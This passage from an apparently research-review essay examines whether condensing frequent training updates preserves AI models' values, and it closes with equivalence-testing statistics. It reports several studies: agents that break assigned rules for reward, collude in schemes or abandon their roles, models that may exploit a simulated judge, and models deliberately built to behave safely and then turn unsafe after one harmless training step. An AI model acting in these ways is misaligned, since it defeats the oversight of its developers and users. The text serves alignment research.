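- **Periodic.** After every 400 batches of 64 prompts (25,600 choices), the latest version writes the next answers. Each time, the researchers retrain both models from their starting points on all the data so far.
- **Online.** The latest version writes the answers for every batch, and both models change a little after each one.
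- **Online with directed exploration.** This works like online training, but it asks for feedback on the pairs of answers whose outcome the reward model is least sure of.

All the methods with fresh answers beat offline training at the same number of choices, measured by how often the simulated judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. With directed exploration, fewer than 20,000 choices matched the result offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from both frequent updates and better selection of questions, so it overstates the effect of frequency alone. Asghari and colleagues also state that periodic training's advantage over offline training grows as the period gets shorter, but they tested only one period.

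Frequent updates also had a drawback, as earlier online methods improved for some number of batches and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented it by adding a small positive constant to the training signal. Without the constant, the signal was the probability that one answer beats the other, minus one half, so it pushed losing answers down as strongly as it pushed winning ones up. The constant plausibly helps because pushing an answer down doesn't determine which answer should replace it.

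The same simulated judge provided the feedback and graded the final models, so if online training had taught the models to exploit a weakness in that judge, such as a preference for confident wording, their scores would have gone up. This experiment is good evidence that fresh answers make learning faster, but it can't show whether they make models exploit the judge more.

### How long old answers stay useful

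Generating new answers takes a lot of computation even without human judges, so Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) studied how long a model can train on old ones in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*. GRPO is a method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They call the number of optimizer steps taken on each set of generated answers its *staleness*. A typical value is 4, and they raised it to 1,024.

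With ordinary GRPO, this lowered average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 47.3% to 41.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 50.3% to 41.2% for Qwen3-8B. Part of the problem was the usual cap on how much each token's probability can change before the token stops contributing to training. As the model moved away from the version that wrote the answers, more tokens reached the cap. With a looser cap, accuracy rose quickly at first but collapsed partway through.

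Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to below-average answers. After many steps on the same answers, some of their tokens had become thousands of times less likely, but training kept adjusting the tokens that followed, which the current model would almost never reach. Skipping a below-average answer once it contained such a token prevented the collapse. With this rule and the looser cap, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 48.0% and Qwen3-8B scored 48.2% at a staleness of 1,024, and training took about a third less time on average over five models.

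They then held the number of optimizer steps at 4,096 and changed how often the model generated new answers:

| Sets of answers generated | Steps on each set | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 47.3% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 48.0% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 46.1% |
| 1 | 4,096 | 45.7% |

Going from eight sets to one lowered the average score by 1.6 points, which is less than the seed noise in some of the fine-tuning experiments discussed earlier. Some individual tests changed more. Accuracy on AMC24, a mathematics contest, was 47.2% with four sets and 37.2% with one. Tian and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, so a model that got worse near the end would still look good. A laboratory studying drift needs results for the last version, because that is the one users would have.

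In another test, the model generated its answers only once, and the batch size varied. Training with a batch size of 32 took 1,259 steps and reached an average accuracy of 44.2%, while a batch size of 256 took 157 steps and reached 41.9%. Old answers thus remained useful for over a thousand steps, and many small steps worked better than a few large ones. All these runs used answers from the same version of the model, so they test the size of optimizer steps rather than how often a developer should collect new feedback.

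Rang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Policy*, found a similar tolerance in distillation, where a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student, with a billion weights, wrote answers to a large set of prompts, the teacher supplied probabilities for each token, and the student trained on these for ten epochs. The researchers varied how often the student refreshed its answers during training. With no refresh, the average score on eleven benchmarks was 62.78. One refresh halfway through raised it to 64.37, and two gave 64.17, with about three times as much computation as no refresh. The gap between one refresh and two is probably noise.

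In both experiments, the feedback came from a source that was the same for every version of the model, either a checker of mathematical answers or a fixed teacher. Rang and colleagues also filtered out answers that were likely for the student but very unlikely for the teacher. That makes sense for teaching a small model, but it would be a bad idea in a study of drift, because a new, unwanted behaviour would probably produce such answers at first.

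All these comparisons measured capability or the preferences of a simulated judge, not values. In the example with needless questions, the model trained with a single merged update might match the one trained on the full stream on every mathematics problem and still behave very differently with users. The evidence supports using a handful of refreshes instead of hundreds to teach a skill with a reliable reward, but it gives little guidance for rewards that a model can game.

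### Thresholds

In the example above, the bad habit grew smoothly. If behaviour instead has a tipping point, a condensed stream could end just before it, and the model would look safe. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Alignment Tipping Process* that agents learning from experience can abandon their training in this way, and that the change then reinforces itself.

In their experiments, they first prepared models by training them with DPO or GRPO to follow rules. They then ran several rounds of what they call self-evolution, in which the weights stayed fixed and the prompt included a growing record of earlier choices and rewards. These rounds are therefore not training updates, and clearing the record would return the model to its starting behaviour.

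In one test, the model played characters with a rule to follow, such as a baker told to buy flour only from one shop, and breaking the rule paid better. The table shows how often models broke the rule over 64 test prompts:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 6 | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rule training | 42.2% | 57.8% | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with DPO | 29.7% | 43.8% | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with GRPO | 23.4% | 46.9% | 23.5 |
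| Llama-3.1-8B, no rule training | 50.0% | 73.4% | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with DPO | 18.8% | 45.3% | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO | 7.8% | 20.3% | 12.5 |

The models without rule training drifted about as much as the others, so the record seems to have pushed all of them in the same direction. Rule training mostly lowered the starting point. Most of the rates rose gradually, with little sign of a tipping point. The largest jump among the Qwen models, from 23.4% to 40.6% between the first two rounds of the GRPO version, is a change of 11 prompts out of 64.

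The evidence for thresholds is stronger when several agents interact. Eight copies of a model each decided whether to join a collusive scheme, which succeeded only if enough of them joined. Every agent then saw what the others had done. In one run with a threshold of four, five agents joined in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When the first attempts failed, collusion often fell to nearly zero by the last round.

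Chance can decide which norm such a group adopts. If each of the eight agents joins with a probability of 40%, at least four of them join in 41% of first rounds. Identical groups could therefore end up with opposite norms, and the average over many runs would describe none of them. Two single runs could differ by chance alone, so a laboratory testing a condensed stream on such a system would have to compare how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

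The number of rounds can matter too. In a six-round bargaining game with eight agents, models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family mostly kept to their assigned roles at first but often began to abandon them around the third round, which a two-round experiment would not have shown. Abandoning roles isn't inevitable, since a smaller model that Han and colleagues had trained with DPO to keep to its role rarely broke it in any of the six rounds.

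None of this shows that repeated weight updates have a tipping point, but changes in context could enter the weights if a developer trains on answers from long sessions. For example, a model's record of easy tasks might lead it to stop using a calculator, as happened in another of Han and colleagues' tests, and users might approve of its quick answers. The next update would reinforce the habit, and new sessions would start with it. With frequent updates this could happen repeatedly, while a single merged update would train on the habit only once. Han and colleagues did not test this loop, because they never retrained a model on the answers it gave during the rounds.

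## How to test a condensed stream against the full one

A laboratory could test much of this on its own models with a short stream. Ten days at one update every five hours makes 48 updates, or about 1.8 million examples if the updates are as large as in the 90-day example. The laboratory would run this stream at full frequency and at κ = 2, 4 and 8. It would test each version with three data orders (original, shuffled and reversed) and repeat every combination with several seeds.

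### Recorded feedback and live feedback

The experiment needs two parts, because condensing changes both the calculation and the feedback that the model receives.

In the recorded part, the laboratory saves the feedback from one full-frequency run and trains the other runs on it, so the data are identical and only the step size and the order differ. Here κ applies to the optimizer steps, so a run at κ = 8 uses batches of 256 examples and, under the square-root rule, 2.83 times the learning rate. Merging the updates without enlarging the steps would test little, because a run that carries over its optimizer state is almost the same run with fewer pauses.

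In the live part, κ applies to the updates and the steps stay small. Each run collects new feedback on its latest version's answers from a fixed judge model that stands in for the users. Merging leaves 24, 12 or 6 updates. Reversing the order here means reversing the sequence of users' questions, because the answers don't exist yet.

The laboratory then runs the same value test on every endpoint, for instance the 550 questions that Bhatia and colleagues assembled, along with a set of dangerous requests. The main result for each run is its drift magnitude on each topic. The test should be long, since score differences in Zhang and colleagues' experiment shrank sharply with more questions. The laboratory should also test the starting model. If the full stream moves a stance by only 4 points and the laboratory tolerates a difference of 5, the starting model, with none of the updates, would pass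 as a good copy of the full stream's endpoint.

The laboratory should compare the runs twice, once after equal data and once at matched loss. It can measure the loss of each arm (a combination of κ and order) on a held-out sample with equal numbers of examples from each of the ten days. It should also report the loss on early and late days separately, because a shuffled run and an original-order run can have the same average loss while one fits the first day much better. If a condensed run ends at a higher loss than the full run, the laboratory can compare it with an earlier checkpoint of the full run that has the same loss.

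The competing views predict different results:

| View | Recorded feedback, larger κ | Recorded feedback, other orders | Live feedback, fewer updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling rules preserve values | No gap at equal data until κ gets too large | No gap if the feedback stays similar over the ten days | No prediction |
| Values follow the loss | Possible gap at equal data, none at matched loss | Possible gap at equal data, none at matched loss | Possible gap at equal data, none at matched loss |
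| Order leaves lasting traces | Gap even at matched loss, growing roughly with κ − 1 | Gap between original and reversed order even at κ = 1 | Gap if merging also mixes the topics |
| The feedback loop drives the drift | No gap | No gap | Gap that grows as updates get fewer |

A gap between the original and reversed orders could also come from longer answers in the later data, as in Rao and colleagues' first results, so the laboratory should check that each day's data is similar in length and format.

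### Why finding no difference proves little

Suppose the laboratory runs the full stream and the κ = 8 stream three times each, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. Any difference below about 6.8 points would then be non-significant in an ordinary test. The condensed stream could change refusals by 6 points and the laboratory would report finding no difference.

According to Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, one of the most widespread misreadings in science is to take a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. Such a result can mean that no meaningful difference exists, or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to find it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models shrunk to save computation, noting that a small enough test can't detect any difference.

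Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined a comparison of two ways to train an image model. The average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a difference under 0.01 would have been too small to matter. But each method had been run only twice. In simulations with the same amount of noise, two runs of each method established equivalence only about 3% of the time, even when the methods were exactly equal. They calculated that the experiment needed about 12 runs of each.

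### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test assumes that the two streams produce meaningfully different results unless the data show otherwise, whereas an ordinary significance test assumes no difference. The laboratory first chooses a tolerance, the largest difference it is willing to ignore, such as 3 points. It then tests two assumptions, that the model trained on the condensed stream scores at least 3 points higher than the model trained on the full one, and that it scores at least 3 points lower. If the laboratory can reject both at the 5% level, it can conclude that the difference is smaller than 3 points. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST. It is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and 3 points.

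Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, distinguishes four outcomes, because a difference can be statistically significant or not, and equivalence can be established or not. These invented results all assume a standard deviation of 3 points and a tolerance of 3:

| Runs per arm | Measured difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalence established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −5.2 to 5.2 | No | No |
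| 18 | 0.9 | −0.8 to 2.6 | No | Yes |
| 18 | 1.5 | −0.2 to 3.2 | No | No |
| 18 | 2.5 | 0.8 to 4.2 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes | Yes |

Three runs per arm are too few to show that the condensed and full streams produce the same score, even if their averages are identical. With 100 runs per arm, the laboratory can detect a small change in the score from condensing and show that it is too small to matter.

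The laboratory has to set the tolerance before seeing the results, based on the purpose of the study. For example, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points within a group of eight models because that group differed from another by 30 to 48 points. A study of drift could set its tolerance to a fraction of the drift it expects. If the full stream moves a stance by 15 points, a tolerance of 3 points requires the condensed stream to reproduce that change to within a fifth of its size.

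Readers may disagree with the tolerance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting the tightest tolerance that the data support. For the 1.5-point difference in the table, that is 3.2 points, which is more informative than a bare "no".

### How many runs it takes

If the true difference is zero, the number of runs per arm needed for 80% power is

n ≥ 2 · ((1.645 + 1.28) · σ / δ)²

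where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the tolerance. Power is the chance that the experiment establishes equivalence when the two streams really are equivalent. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each one-sided test. The 1.28 comes from splitting the 20% risk of failure between the two ends of the tolerance.

With σ = 3 and δ = 3, the formula gives 17.1, so the laboratory needs 18 runs per arm. With δ = 5 it gives 6.2, so about 7 runs are enough. (A correction for small samples leaves the 18 unchanged and turns the 7 into 8.) These are the most favourable figures, because a real difference inside the tolerance uses up part of the margin:

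| True difference | Runs per arm, tolerance 3 | Runs per arm, tolerance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 7 |
| 1 | 28 | 8 |
| 2 | 112 | 13 |

The number of runs needed depends as much on the noise as on the tolerance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured 4.4 points of noise between training runs, and at that level a tolerance of 3 points would take 37 runs per arm. Longer tests help only a little, because training contributed about twice as much variance as the sampling of test questions in their study. If the 3 points of noise in the example split the same way, even an unlimited number of questions would only cut the runs per arm from 18 to 12.

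Testing all four values of κ in all three orders takes 12 arms. With 18 ten-day runs per arm, that is 216 runs, which use as much training data as 24 complete 90-day streams. It makes sense to start with the three arms most likely to differ: the full stream in its original order, the full stream reversed, and κ = 8 in the original order. Those 54 runs use as much data as six complete streams. The laboratory could also use a smaller model, but it would then have to assume that the result carries over to the larger one.

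Testing several topics raises the number of runs needed. Bhatia and colleagues' questions cover 11 topics, and all of them must pass to support the claim that condensing preserves values on every topic. If each has an 80% chance of passing and the topics are independent, all 11 pass only about 9% of the time. Raising that joint chance to 80% takes about 32 runs per arm. Averaging over topics would need fewer runs, but it can hide changes that cancel out. In Knopov and Shvai's example, the two methods differed by 0.028 on one test set and by 0.012 in the opposite direction on another.

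The laboratory also has to estimate σ, usually from a small pilot. Knopov and Shvai tested pilots of five runs per method on a public collection of 1,000 small image networks that differed only in their seeds. Two-thirds of the pilots led to experiments that were too small, and power was 60 to 66% instead of the intended 80%. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of σ raised power to 78 to 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

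Their formula also assumes that the scores are roughly bell-shaped. Misalignment scores may not be, since misalignment can appear with one seed and not another, as it did for Schreiber and Goldstein. If condensing makes one run in ten go badly wrong, there is a 59% chance of seeing no bad runs in five, and a 15% chance of seeing none in 18. The laboratory should therefore report how many runs in each arm went wrong, as well as the averages.

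### Why equal scores are not enough

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, show how little equal scores can guarantee about the next update. They deliberately built versions of two open models that behaved well on the usual tests but badly after a single optimizer step on 32 ordinary instruction examples. These are the scores for the 3-billion-weight Llama model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

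| Measure | Original, before | Original, after | Built version, before | Built version, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.954 | 0.085 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 0.588 | 0.582 | 0.549 | 0.062 |
| Recall of facts that it should have forgotten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

After training on harmless data, a model that had refused nearly all the harmful requests answered most of them. The original model barely changed.

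Bakman and colleagues also prove that no test of answers alone, however long, can rule this out. Different weights can give the same answers, as with the query and key matrices that Kim rescaled. If part of a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1. But one small gradient step changes the product w₁w₂ in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the same training step changes the second model's output about 50 times as much.

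The effect appeared at step sizes of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ but not at 10⁻⁵. This doesn't show that small steps are safe, because Bakman and colleagues built a separate model for each step size. The Llama version for 10⁻⁵ was already failing the safety tests before the extra step, scoring 0.71 on one where the original scored 0.97, and the step made no difference. The missing effect may therefore reflect a failure to build such a model for very small steps.

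They don't claim that ordinary training produces hair-trigger models, but they think milder forms may occur naturally, such as misalignment that appears after several harmless updates. A condensed stream is unlikely to produce a hair-trigger model by accident. But the model it produces could easily differ from the full-stream model in a milder way, as with rehearsal priming, where models with similar scores relearned an old behaviour at different speeds.

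So both sets of endpoints should receive the same further training and then take the value test again, with the same tolerance. The laboratory could use three kinds of further training:

- the next few days of the stream, to see whether the two sets of models stay together in normal use
- a short course of ordinary instructions, to look for values that harmless training dislodges
- a small amount of training toward an unwanted behaviour, to compare how quickly the models learn it

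The last of these needs a control for general learning speed, such as a neutral skill. Runs that continue the stream should keep their own optimizer state, because that state can differ even when the scores match. The further training should use more than one kind of data. When Bakman and colleagues replaced the instructions with maths problems, the built Llama model's AdvBench score fell only from 0.954 to 0.923, so testing with maths alone would have missed the problem.

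### Extrapolating when no full-length run exists

After the short experiment, the laboratory may know that κ = 8 is safe over ten days. It still won't have a 90-day run at full frequency, because it condensed the stream to avoid one, so it has to extrapolate in both κ and run length.

When optimizer steps are merged, the second-order error should in theory grow roughly in proportion to κ − 1, so results at larger κ can be extrapolated to the full stream at κ = 1. If the laboratory runs the 90-day stream at κ = 4 and κ = 8, and the models refuse an average of 92% and 90% of dangerous requests, the refusal rate falls by half a point per unit of κ. The full stream should then end at about 93.5%. The standard error of this estimate is nearly twice that of each measured average. A run at κ = 2 would test the linear fit, which gives 93% at that point.

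The line can't be extended to larger κ in the same way. Scaling rules can fail abruptly, as they did for Goyal and colleagues above about 8,000 images per batch, and Adam's averages reach a limit at κ = 10 with the usual settings. Results at κ = 2, 4 and 8 therefore support a study at κ = 6, but they are weak evidence for one at κ = 12 and no evidence for one at κ = 50.

With live feedback, there is no reason to expect a straight line at all. Take the flawed reward from the earlier example, which multiplies the odds of a needless question by 1.1 at each update, starting from 1% of answers. Over ten days it gives:

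| κ | Updates | Needless questions at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 12 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 24 | 9.0% |
| 1 | 48 | 49% |

A lab with only the three condensed runs could plot the share against the number of updates, extend a line through the last two points, and predict 21% for the full stream, less than half the true figure. Plotting the log odds instead would give the right answer, but only because the flaw in this example compounds at a constant rate, and a lab facing an unknown flaw can't know whether it does the same.

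Extrapolating to a longer stream is harder. A 90-day stream is nine times as long as the ten-day test. If later training erases the differences that condensing causes, a gap of 1 point after ten days is still about 1 point at the end. If the differences are random and independent, the gap grows to about 3 points, and if they are always in the same direction, it grows to 9. The laboratory can get a hint from existing checkpoints by checking whether the gap grew between day 5 and day 10. But some behaviour appears only late. No curve fitted to the first 8 steps of Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek-V3.1 would have predicted its later misalignment.

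A company that has already deployed a model for 90 days has one full-length run, and it can train 18 condensed runs on the recorded feedback to compare with it. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the 90% interval for the difference extends about 5.4 points either way, so the comparison cannot establish equivalence within 3 points. The company can still conclude that condensing failed if the deployed model's score differs from the average of the condensed runs by more than about 6.5 points.
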